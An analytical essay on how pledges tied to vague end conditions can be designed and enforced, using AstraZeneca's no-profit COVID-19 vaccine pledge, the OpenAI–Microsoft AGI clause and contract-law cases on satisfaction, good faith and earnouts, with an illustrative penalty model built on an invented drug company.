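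The same results contain the best public evidence on whether AstraZeneca profited from the vaccine. In the first nine months of 2021, the vaccine brought in $2,219 million in revenue and reduced the company's earnings by three cents a share. With about 1.4 billion shares, that is a loss of roughly $40 million, or 2% of the revenue. By its own accounting, AstraZeneca therefore appears to have sold the vaccine at about cost overall. We can't tell from the total whether some buyers paid more than cost and others less, or whether an outside auditor would have accepted every item it counted.

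### Promises attached to doses

Unlike the Brazilian memorandum, the European contract tied the at-cost price to a number of doses that AstraZeneca owed the EU. The contract lasted until the company had delivered them, and the price applied to those doses whether or not anyone thought the pandemic was over.

| Buyer | Doses | Price | What limited the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiocruz | 100.4 million | $3.16 a dose | 1 July 2021, unless AstraZeneca considered the pandemic not over |
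| European Union | 300 million, with an option on 100 million more | Cost of Goods | The number of doses |
| United Kingdom | 100 million | No profit | The number of doses |
| CEPI and Gavi | 300 million | $750 million in all, including support for manufacturing | The number of doses; AstraZeneca promised no profit "during the pandemic" |

CEPI and Gavi were buying for COVAX, an international scheme that supplied vaccines to countries including poorer ones. Their payment works out to $2.50 a dose, but this only roughly indicates the price because some of the money went into building capacity. Gavi and the Gates Foundation also funded up to 100 million doses from the Serum Institute for India and other low- and middle-income countries, at no more than $3 a dose.

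The EU benefited from its version of the pledge when AstraZeneca fell far behind on deliveries and the Commission took it to court. To settle the dispute, AstraZeneca agreed to deliver 60 million doses by the end of September 2021, 75 million by the end of the year and 65 million by the end of March 2022. All 200 million came under the original agreement, so the EU still paid cost price for doses that arrived up to nine months after the Brazilian end date. If the EU's price had depended on a date, AstraZeneca could have charged more for late doses and gained from its own delay.

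The protection didn't necessarily extend to further orders. The contract let the two sides agree on "Additional Doses", also at Cost of Goods, but the rest of that clause is blacked out in the Commission's version. Boulet and colleagues, who had access to the full text, write that AstraZeneca kept the right to decide when the pandemic ended. That right would plausibly matter for extra doses, because the two sides had not yet agreed on a quantity.

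### November 2021

Soriot told the Financial Times in May 2021 that he did not know when the pandemic could count as over, and that the decision would be made country by country, according to *AstraZeneca will start making profits from Oxford vaccine* (2021), an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. This approach has some merit, since the disease did not recede everywhere at once. But it fits poorly with a promise about a pandemic, which by definition spans many countries. It would also have required AstraZeneca to make dozens of decisions about when the promise ended instead of one.

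On 12 November 2021 AstraZeneca told investors it expected to "progressively transition the vaccine to modest profitability as new orders are received". Most deliveries in the last quarter would still be made under the original agreements. The company expected only a limited profit that quarter, which it would use to offset the cost of developing an antibody treatment for COVID-19. Soriot said the vaccine would "never be high-priced", as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported.

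The announcement set a new condition for ending the pledge. AstraZeneca had promised to make no profit for a period of time, but now the price depended on when a buyer had ordered. Countries that had signed early kept their terms, and later buyers would pay more unless they belonged to a protected group. This was convenient for AstraZeneca, which didn't have to reopen any contract, but harder on countries that had ordered late because they were short of money or had waited for a promised donation.

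Soriot justified the decision by saying the company had consulted experts and concluded that COVID-19 was entering an "endemic phase", according to The Irish Times' *AstraZeneca to take profits from Covid vaccine sales*. An endemic disease circulates continuously at a fairly steady level. City AM's *Covid-19 global pandemic to be ‘regional epidemic’ by next year* reports that he told Sky News most of the world would be in a "different phase" by 2022, closer to a regional epidemic than a global pandemic. He was ending a promise that covered the duration of the pandemic on the basis of a forecast that the pandemic would soon be over.

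Events went against the forecast from the start. Aripaka and Burger (2021) noted for Reuters that infections in Europe were already rising on the day of the announcement, and two weeks later the WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern. In 2020 AstraZeneca had said it would seek guidance from global organisations. The WHO was the obvious one, and it kept its emergency in force for 539 days after the announcement.

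In AstraZeneca's favour, it seems not to have ended the promise on the earliest date it had allowed itself. Vaccine sales from July to September 2021 added only about one cent a share to its earnings, or roughly $15 million on revenue of $1,050 million. This suggests the company was not trying to end the promise as soon as it could, although fixed prices in its existing contracts left it little choice over many of those doses.

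For new orders, AstraZeneca kept the no-profit price only for low-income countries. A year earlier, Oxford had said the price would apply permanently to low- and middle-income countries. The charity Oxfam (2021) accused AstraZeneca of breaking "repeated and celebrated public promises" at a time when 98% of people in the poorest countries were not fully vaccinated. Oxfam also said it understood that 75 middle-income countries, including Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa, fell outside the commitment, and asked AstraZeneca to confirm that it would not profit from any of them.

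AstraZeneca could argue that the promise had expired for rich countries, because it had never said who would judge the end of the pandemic. It could not argue this for middle-income countries, because the promise to them was "in perpetuity". A profitable sale to Indonesia would therefore go against the November 2020 promise whatever the state of the pandemic. AstraZeneca's best defence is that the words were Oxford's, but Oxford had described the commitment as a joint one, and Soriot had reaffirmed the company's "no-profit pledge" on the same day.

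A lot of money depended on where AstraZeneca drew this line. In the first nine months of 2021, more than half of its vaccine revenue, $1,139 million, came from what it calls emerging markets, a group that includes many middle-income countries. Another $736 million came from Europe.

### Four possible end dates

The vaccine's sales figures give a rough idea of how much the choice of end date mattered. The WHO ended its COVID-19 emergency 673 days after the date in the Brazilian memorandum.

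| End date | Days after 1 July 2021 | What the reported figures show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2021, default in the Fiocruz memorandum | 0 | Vaccine revenue of $1,050 million in the next three months would have fallen outside the promise |
| 12 November 2021, AstraZeneca's announcement | 134 | Revenue of $2,219 million up to the end of September fell inside it |
| 31 March 2022, last delivery date in the EU settlement | 273 | The EU was due 200 million doses at cost between the settlement and this date |
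| 5 May 2023, end of the WHO emergency | 673 | New orders throughout 2022 and into spring 2023 would have been at cost |

If AstraZeneca had added 20% to all its prices from 1 July 2021, it would have received an extra $210 million in revenue by the end of September on the same number of doses. It would have received less in practice, because contracts such as the EU's fixed the price. If the pledge had ended only on a WHO decision, AstraZeneca would have given up its profit on new orders for another year and a half. That would have cost the company a lot only if it sold many more doses, and by then buyers could choose from several other vaccines.

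AstraZeneca made its promise in April 2020 but had no authorised vaccine to sell in Britain until 30 December. If the promise had ended on 1 July 2021, it would have restrained the company's prices there for only 183 days, or about six of its fourteen months. Counting from authorisation, the announcement of November 2021 came after 317 days and the end of the WHO emergency after 856. The promise therefore applied to new orders for a little over a third of the time that it would have under a WHO trigger.

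### Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer

Johnson & Johnson also promised a vaccine at no profit, but "for emergency pandemic use". This wording limits the promise by how people use the vaccine as well as by when they buy it. It could cover every dose a government gives during a pandemic, but it doesn't specify who decides when the pandemic is over. It could instead cover only doses sold under a regulator's emergency authorisation. The promise might then end for a country as soon as its regulator granted full approval, a decision that doesn't depend on whether people can afford the vaccine.

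The two companies' prices also show that a buyer can infer little about price from a no-profit promise. In October 2020 AstraZeneca expected to charge about $3 a dose and Johnson & Johnson about $10, The Hill reported. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed one dose and AstraZeneca's needed two, so the difference per person was smaller, at $10 against $6. The remaining difference may reflect different costs or different ideas about which costs to count, and a health ministry comparing the two offers could not tell which from the promises.

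Pfizer refused to make such a promise. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea of forgoing profit on COVID-19 vaccines "very fanatic and radical" in July 2020, and the company expected a "marginal" profit, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca puts a time limit on its COVID-19 'no-profit' pledge*. By November 2021 Pfizer was reporting a margin in the high-20% range, which it split with its partner BioNTech, and expected $36 billion in vaccine sales for the year. CPHI Online reported that third-quarter vaccine revenue was about $13 billion for Pfizer, about $5 billion for Moderna and about $1 billion for AstraZeneca.

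Oxfam accused AstraZeneca of breaking its promise, although the company had by far the smallest revenue of the three. Pfizer avoided that accusation because it had made no such promise. For buyers, the comparison still favours the promise, despite its faults. In November 2020 Médecins Sans Frontières, despite its criticism, acknowledged that AstraZeneca's $3 to $4 a dose was the lowest price any company had announced for a potential COVID-19 vaccine. However, a board that looked only at the headlines might decide never to promise anything.

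## Endings tied to a vague milestone: the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

AstraZeneca tied its promise to the end of a pandemic, which people could at least track through infections and deaths. OpenAI and Microsoft tied much of their contract to the arrival of AGI, which nobody had built or knew how to measure. They changed the clause several times after 2019, and in April 2026 they stopped relying on it for their main payments.

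### A licence for everything before AGI

Microsoft pledged $1 billion in 2019 to OpenAI, a nonprofit research organisation that had just added a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would change its focus. Its solution was to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

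The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement, and nothing OpenAI published gave Microsoft a vote. Once the board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the AGI system.

OpenAI presented the clause as a way to protect its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If a system can do most paid work better than people can, whoever controls it will have extraordinary wealth and power. A charity that exists to share those benefits would defeat its own purpose if it sold the system in advance to pay for computers. The clause let OpenAI raise money from its earlier technology while keeping AGI under the nonprofit's control. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company as writing, "The board determines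 when we've attained AGI".

A nonprofit board is a better judge than a drug company's chief executive, because it answers to a mission and not to shareholders. But OpenAI's board also controlled the business that would benefit from declaring AGI, so it was not neutral.

Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* describes the clause as OpenAI's "escape hatch". Microsoft had a lot to lose, since it had invested about $13 billion by the time the article appeared and had built OpenAI's models into products such as its Copilot assistant. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI withhold its best system from Microsoft and perhaps sell it to a competitor. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and money, and could have ended up in court against its main supplier if Microsoft thought the declaration was false. The possibility of a declaration may therefore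 have been more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than an actual declaration would have been.

It was also unclear how much Microsoft would lose. OpenAI wrote that the commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", which suggests that Microsoft could keep using the older models but would not receive the new one. But TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the existing licences and commercial terms as ending once the board announced AGI. On that reading, Microsoft might have had to replace the models its customers were already using.

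The arrangement also had a fixed end date, so reaching AGI could only end it earlier. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, the revenue sharing and its exclusive rights over OpenAI's APIs (the interfaces through which other companies' software uses its models) would continue through 2030.

### Two definitions of AGI

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

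The definition leaves a judge with several choices. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best specialists, and a system might outperform them on quality, on cost or on both. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages. Suppose that 40% of a country's wages pay for physical work, such as building and nursing, and that a system outperforms people at four-fifths of everything else. The system just misses the threshold if the judge counts all wages (48%), but passes easily if the judge leaves out physical work because the system has no body (80%).

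The milestone may also become harder to reach as the technology improves. Once software does a task cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and the task becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work. A system could take over most of today's bookkeeping, translation and programming and still fall short, because humans would still be better at most of the work that people then paid for. The parties could avoid this by fixing a list of tasks and their value on the day they sign, but the list would look dated within a few years.

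In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI very differently. According to documents that OpenAI had reportedly given to investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes the passage, and the public evidence for the threshold comes largely from The Information's report.

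The $100 billion threshold is vague because it rests on a system's "ability to generate" that much profit, so somebody has to forecast what the system could earn. OpenAI could have argued that a new model was capable of earning $100 billion over ten years, and Microsoft could have replied that the model hadn't earned that yet. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company might make $100 billion by selling advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, or build AGI and earn little because competitors had built it too.

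The threshold makes more sense as protection for Microsoft. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at the time, and the reported threshold matched that cap. OpenAI therefore could not have invoked the clause against Microsoft until its systems were capable of earning enough to pay those investors in full. That is close to an ordinary repayment term, and it fits poorly with the clause's stated purpose, because a nonprofit worried about a dangerous system would want to withhold it from commercial use even if it earned nothing.

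### The October 2025 terms

The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. It added a requirement that an expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

The new terms also made a declaration of AGI matter less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Under the old clause, the nonprofit could have denied Microsoft access to AGI. Most of the clause's protection for the nonprofit's mission was gone six months before April 2026, when several commentators say the clause ended.

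Some protection may have survived in the rules on research methods, since Microsoft's rights to these would end early if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI counted models intended only for research or internal use as research IP. If it built AGI and used it only inside the company, Microsoft could apparently lose its rights to the system on the day of verification, even though it could use the same system through 2032 if OpenAI released it as a product. But OpenAI also wrote that research IP doesn't include a model's weights or architecture, and it's hard to see what is left of a model without them. In notes on the agreement, Lockwood also found the division between research and other IP unclear.

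The panel mattered more to the revenue share than the board had. In January 2025, the payments were due to end in 2030. According to the October announcement, they would continue until the panel verified AGI, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". The companies didn't explain that phrase or publish a final date. On the published terms, OpenAI might have had to keep paying indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI.

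Until AGI, Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API. In return for these and other terms, OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which the companies described as far above the amount then used to train leading models.

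### What the panel could solve

Three separate things can go wrong with an ending condition like this. The wording may be so vague that honest people can't agree on whether the event has happened. Whoever decides may have a stake in the answer. And so much money may depend on one yes-or-no decision that both sides have a reason to fight over it, even if the wording is clear and whoever decides is honest.

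The panel mainly addressed the conflict of interest in letting OpenAI judge whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft by announcing AGI whenever it suited the company, because outsiders could refuse to confirm the claim. Microsoft most needed this protection, since it would lose money if the declaration came too early.

The panel offered less protection against OpenAI declaring AGI too late or never, because under the published terms it could act only after a declaration. If OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid alarming regulators, nobody else had a published right to call in the experts. The public might care more about this failure than about a premature declaration, but it wasn't a party to the contract.

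How independent the panel would have been is impossible to judge. TechRadar pointed out that there were open questions about who would sit on it, who would choose them and how they would decide. The companies never published the answers. They also didn't publish:

- the test the panel would apply, or which definition of AGI it would use
- what evidence OpenAI would have to give it
- whether the members had to be unanimous, and how long they had to decide
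- whether either company could appeal
- whether OpenAI could try again after a refusal, and how soon

Allowing repeated declarations could greatly increase the risk of a wrong approval. Suppose a careful panel wrongly approves one premature declaration in ten. If OpenAI makes five premature declarations and the panel judges each independently, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring a year between declarations or by making the losing company pay the panel's costs.

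Finding suitable members would also have been difficult. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for an AI developer, own shares in one or receive research money from one. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one member and those two choose a third. That balances the two companies' interests, but it may leave one person with the deciding vote. The members would also have needed access to an unreleased system on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI would have had an incentive to show them the tasks the system does best.

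An expert panel can help somewhat with vague wording. Courts regularly decide whether someone acted "reasonably", and people accept the result because the court has the authority to settle the matter. A panel could have given OpenAI and Microsoft a similarly final answer on AGI, but they couldn't have planned around it beforehand. Companies can predict what a judge will decide from earlier cases, and the panel had no earlier cases. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, noted that people disagree about what AGI would look like and whether it is possible at all.

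The panel did not reduce the amount of money at stake. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI earns $50 billion a year from the start of 2026 and owes Microsoft a fifth of it, or $10 billion a year. OpenAI will have paid $20 billion if the panel verifies AGI at the end of 2027, but $50 billion if the panel refuses then and approves a second declaration only at the end of 2030. The refusal is worth $30 billion to Microsoft, although the technology might be almost the same the day before the decision and the day after. Each company would have had strong reasons to lobby the panel's members, challenge their appointment and sue over the result.

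### A date and a cap

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the two companies' agreement still stood. The companies wrote that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they didn't reveal the definition. On 27 April, they announced terms under which the revenue share no longer depended on AGI.

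| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody needs to, for the published terms |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Through 2030, or until AGI if earlier | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Technology before AGI, through 2030 | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, without exclusivity |
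| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No separate public rule | Until verification or through 2030, whichever is first | No public information |

OpenAI would pay the same percentage as before through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The companies published neither the percentage nor the cap. Microsoft stopped paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI, and OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider.

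Willison and Field (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*) both took the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead. This is clearly right for the revenue share but less certain for research methods. The announcement doesn't mention those methods, the panel or the limits on Microsoft's computing power, so a small part of the clause could still be in force.

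OpenAI said the change would simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. A fixed date does achieve that, and neither company gains by hurrying or delaying an announcement of AGI. Microsoft no longer risks losing its payments to an early declaration, and OpenAI won't have to keep paying forever if a panel won't agree that AGI has been reached.

The original clause released OpenAI from its commercial terms if its technology became extraordinarily valuable. A cap can have a similar effect without anyone having to decide what counts as AGI, because, unlike a fixed end date, it ends the payments sooner if revenue grows faster. In the example above, suppose the companies set the cap at $35 billion. With steady revenue, OpenAI would reach it in the middle of 2029. If its revenue doubled every year instead, it would owe $10 billion for 2026, $20 billion for 2027 and $40 billion for 2028,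 and would reach the cap in February 2028.

This also removes the cliff edge. Every dollar of revenue moves OpenAI a little closer to the cap, so no single decision is worth $30 billion. The threshold reported in 2024 had already turned AGI into a sum of money, but it depended on what a system was able to earn. The cap depends on what OpenAI has actually paid, which accountants can check. (If the companies set it very high, of course, OpenAI may never reach it and only the date will matter.)

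The companies probably dropped the milestone for commercial reasons as well as its bad design. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, but Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI. To get out of them early, OpenAI had to persuade the panel that it had built AGI or persuade Microsoft to renegotiate, and renegotiating was surely easier. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute its platform for AI agents, and that Microsoft had hinted at a dispute over the deal without going to court.

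Microsoft had its own reasons to accept a looser partnership. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought it would help distract regulators concerned about customers becoming locked in to Microsoft. His colleague David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic, a competing developer. These explanations are compatible with the companies' stated wish for certainty, and the public record doesn't show which reason mattered most.

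The new terms work well for sharing revenue between the two companies, but they don't serve the purpose OpenAI originally gave for the clause. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028 and sells it as a product, Microsoft's licence will cover the system for about four more years, whatever the nonprofit's board thinks of the risks. A date could replace the milestone as a limit on payments, but a nonprofit that wants to keep a dangerous system out of commercial use still needs someone to recognise that system.

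### A federal definition of "super intelligence"

In September 2026 it briefly looked as if the US government might supply the missing definition. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which set a 60-day deadline for proposing a federal definition of "super intelligence". An official definition could, in principle, let companies tie a promise to something outside their control.

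The order mostly changes terminology. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, federal agencies must use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications wherever the law permits. For now the two terms mean the same thing. The existing legal definition, from a 2020 statute, broadly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which would include an ordinary film recommendation system.

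Most people use "superintelligence" very differently from the order. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. If a company promised today to restrict its conduct "until super intelligence exists" and adopted the order's meaning, its promise would already have expired.

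The president's science adviser had until 28 November to send him a proposed definition, with an assessment of whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. No proposal appears to have become public by early December. The adviser may have delivered one privately, since the order doesn't require the White House to publish it.

In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' disclosures to investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The SEC would probably need formal rulemaking to bind companies, and could be sued for compelling speech. If it succeeded in mandating the term without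 narrowing its meaning, companies might have to describe ordinary software as super intelligence in their filings, and the term would become even less useful in a contract.

Only Congress can change the legal definition, as Arnold & Porter point out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any proposal from Trump's adviser that reaches the new Congress will therefore need support from Trump's opponents, some of whom use "superintelligence" in its stronger sense. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as aimed at one type of AI. If the word had the order's current meaning,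 the ban would cover nearly the whole industry.

Even a good definition wouldn't be enough to end a pledge. The WHO emergency worked as an outside trigger because the director-general had the power to declare it over on a particular day. A statute that defined superintelligence would give companies better wording, but someone would still have to test a system and decide whether it met the definition. Without an official to do that, OpenAI and Microsoft would still have had to choose a panel.

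The progressives' plan also envisioned a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. If Congress created the department and let it certify that a system had passed a defined threshold, a company could tie the end of a promise to that certification. The drafter would have to choose between the definition in force when the promise was made and any definition Congress adopted later. The original definition might become obsolete as the technology changed, but a later one could lengthen or shorten the promise without the consent of the company or the promise's beneficiaries.

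## What happens when the promisor can influence the condition

The expert panel in the 2025 agreement would have taken away OpenAI's final say on whether AGI existed, but OpenAI would still have decided how fast to build the technology and when to ask for a verdict. The power to judge whether a condition has been met is separate from the power to cause or prevent it, and a company can have either one alone.

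A promisor may be able to judge whether a condition has been met, influence whether it is met, or both. AstraZeneca could judge whether the pandemic was over, subject to a duty of good faith, but had little power to end it. A drug company that owes an inventor money "once the regulator approves the drug" can't grant the approval, but it can influence the outcome by applying late or badly. Pfizer had neither power over the WHO emergency that governed its Paxlovid royalties. A company that promises to restrict a product "until our safeguards are adequate" has both, because it builds the safeguards and judges whether they are adequate.

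An outside judge prevents the promisor from deciding whether the condition has been met, but the promisor may still be able to cause or prevent the event itself. If so, the beneficiary also needs some rule about how the promisor behaves in the meantime.

### When it pays to end a pledge early

Let G be the money a company gains by ending a pledge early, p the chance that someone penalises it for doing so, and L what the penalty would cost it in damages, fines and lost business. A company that cares only about money will end the pledge early when

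G > p × L

Suppose Larkfield, the invented drug company, forgoes $40 million a month by selling at cost. If it ends its pledge 12 months early, it gains $480 million. If the chance of a penalty is 0.2, the penalty must exceed $480 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.4 billion, to deter the company. A few weeks of bad headlines are unlikely to cost it that much.

A penalty of fixed size also deters small violations better than large ones. If Larkfield would lose $1 billion however early it ended the pledge, its expected penalty is $200 million, or five months of forgone profit. It would therefore lose money by ending the pledge three months early but make money by ending it twelve months early. In practice, a penalty is probably more likely the more premature the ending looks, which reduces the problem.

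Critics can also punish a company that kept its word. If waiting until the outbreak is really over reduces Larkfield's chance of the same penalty only from 0.2 to 0.05, the penalty now has to exceed $480 million ÷ 0.15, or $3.2 billion, to make waiting worthwhile. Critics who accuse every company of bad faith, whatever it did, give companies less reason to keep their promises.

**Published evidence** makes both mistakes less likely. If Larkfield has to publish its costs and the infection figures it relied on, outsiders can more easily tell a premature ending from an honest one. Suppose this raises the chance of a penalty for a premature ending to 0.5 and removes the risk of punishing an honest one. A penalty of $960 million is then enough to deter a premature ending. But if Larkfield collects the evidence itself, it may be able to choose figures that suit it.

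If an independent panel finds that the outbreak is continuing, the pledge is clearly still in force, and Larkfield violates it by raising its price. With a 0.9 chance of a penalty, a loss of about $533 million is enough to deter Larkfield from doing so.

But the panel will make mistakes. If it wrongly approves one premature request in ten, a request made 12 months early is worth $48 million to Larkfield on average, at patients' expense. A fee for failed requests can remove that incentive. Larkfield would pay the fee nine times out of ten, so with any fee above about $53 million, a premature request would lose money on average. The panel may also refuse a request when the outbreak is over. If it does so one time in ten and Larkfield has to wait six months to ask again, the risk of a first refusal costs Larkfield $24 million on average. A stricter panel wrongly approves fewer requests but wrongly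 refuses more, and a company that expects many wrong refusals may not make the pledge.

**A long-stop date**, on which the pledge ends whatever happens, reduces the gain from ending it early. If that date is five months away, Larkfield can gain at most $200 million by ending the pledge now, so a penalty above $1 billion deters it even without better evidence. However, patients lose the benefit of the pledge if the outbreak continues past that date.

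| Arrangement | Most Larkfield can gain | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $480 million | 0.2 | $2.4 billion |
| Published evidence | $480 million | 0.5 | $960 million |
| Panel refuses and Larkfield ends the pledge anyway | $480 million | 0.9 | $533 million |
| Long-stop date five months away | $200 million | 0.2 | $1 billion |
| Published evidence and the same long-stop date | $200 million | 0.5 | $400 million |

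The model is useful for comparing safeguards, although its figures are invented and real companies also care about things other than money. The model also shows why a fixed date can be dangerous when the promisor controls the event. If a payment Larkfield owes someone depends on a regulator approving a drug by December, Larkfield can avoid the whole payment by being a few weeks late.

### Five tools from contract law

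When one side of a contract controls the condition, courts first ask whether that side has promised anything at all. An **illusory promise** leaves the person who makes it free to do as they like. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor agreed not to collect a debt "until such time as I want my money", and the debtor's wife guaranteed the debt in return. New York's highest court held that her guarantee didn't bind her because the creditor had given no real promise in exchange, even though he had waited about two years. A pledge to sell at cost "for as long as we choose" is illusory for the same reason.

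"Until we judge that the outbreak is over" is better, because the company must make a judgement. Lawyers call this a **satisfaction clause**, and courts apply one of two tests. Under the honest test, the person must really hold the view they claim, even if few others would share it. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), a Michigan court let a father refuse to pay for a portrait of his dead daughter because he didn't like it. Under the reasonable test, the court asks what a sensible person would have concluded. In *Morin v. Baystone* (1983), General Motors rejected the appearance of a factory's aluminium walls, but the builder recovered payment because a reasonable owner would have accepted them.

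American courts tend to use the honest test for matters of taste and the reasonable test for commercial quality, unless the wording clearly requires one of them. The end of an outbreak is more a question of fact than of taste, which favours the reasonable test. But a company that writes "in our sole judgement" is asking for the honest test, and a chief executive who sincerely believes an optimistic forecast would pass it.

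The **duty of good faith** limits even very broad discretion. In *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, a merger agreement let an underwriter cancel a sale if market conditions made it inadvisable in his "absolute judgment". The Delaware Supreme Court held that he still had to act with "sincerity, honesty, fair dealing and good faith". Delaware matters here because many large American companies choose its law for their contracts. The court cited *Blish* in January 2026, in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, and explained that judges use the duty either to require a party to use its discretion honestly and reasonably or to fill a gap when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated.

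Under the **prevention rule**, a party can't use a failed condition to escape a duty if its own breach helped cause the failure. In *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), an investment firm had agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, for $550 million, on condition that its loans came through. After the pandemic began, the firm didn't try hard enough to get the loans, then argued that it didn't have to complete the purchase without them. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered it to do so.

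The rule applies only to wrongful interference. The drug company GSK owed royalties on its lupus medicine Benlysta to DRIT, an investment vehicle, until the last valid claim of certain patents expired. Under the contract, a patent claim no longer counted if GSK had "disclaimed" it, meaning formally given it up. GSK disclaimed the patent and stopped paying. Although GSK had caused the ending condition itself, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for it in *Glaxo Group Limited v. DRIT LP* (2021). The contract gave GSK an unrestricted right to disclaim, as Bloomberg Law's *Glaxo Group Wins Lupus Drug Royalty Fight in Delaware Top Court* (2021) reported, so there was no gap for a duty of good faith to fill. The decision overturned a $57 million verdict, according to Williams & Connolly (2021), the law firm that represented GSK. DRIT could have avoided this by asking for a clause that kept the royalties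 running if GSK gave up the patent voluntarily.

An **efforts clause** deals with the same danger in advance by requiring the promisor to work towards the condition. The usual wording is "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract may define by what the company does for its own similar products (an inward-facing clause) or by what similar companies would do (an outward-facing clause). Troutman Pepper's *Chancery Addresses “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” Clauses* (2024) discusses how this choice affects the evidence that matters in court. With an inward-facing clause, a seller needs to know how the buyer treats its other projects, which it may be able to find out only through a lawsuit.

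All five tools are part of contract law. The duty of good faith arises from a contract, and satisfaction clauses, efforts clauses and the prevention rule affect duties that a contract created. If Larkfield has only issued a press release, none of the five applies.

### Milestone payments

Buyers of young drug and device companies often pay part of the price later, and only if the product reaches certain milestones. These payments, called earnouts, let the two sides agree on a price when they disagree about the product's prospects. After the sale, the buyer owns the product and controls the work on it, so it has some power to avoid paying by keeping the product from reaching a milestone. In the last of the deals below, sellers received a "contingent value right", a tradable right to a later payment.

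| Buyer and company bought | Condition for further payment | Alleged conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, Auris | Up to $2.35 billion for ten milestones | Held back Auris's surgical robot in favour of other aims | Sellers won; final judgment of about $811 million in January 2026, after an appeal |
| Alexion, Syntimmune | Up to $800 million for eight milestones | Withheld the first payment and stopped developing the drug | Sellers won $130 million in 2024 and over $180 million more in 2025 |
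| Cephalon, Ception | Up to $400 million for milestones including approvals | Abandoned one of two uses of an antibody | Buyer won in 2024; appeal court agreed in January 2025 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb, Celgene | $9 for each right if regulators approved three drugs by fixed dates | Handled one application too slowly | Judge dismissed the trustee's first suit in 2024 over its appointment; it sued again |

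#### Johnson & Johnson and the Auris robot

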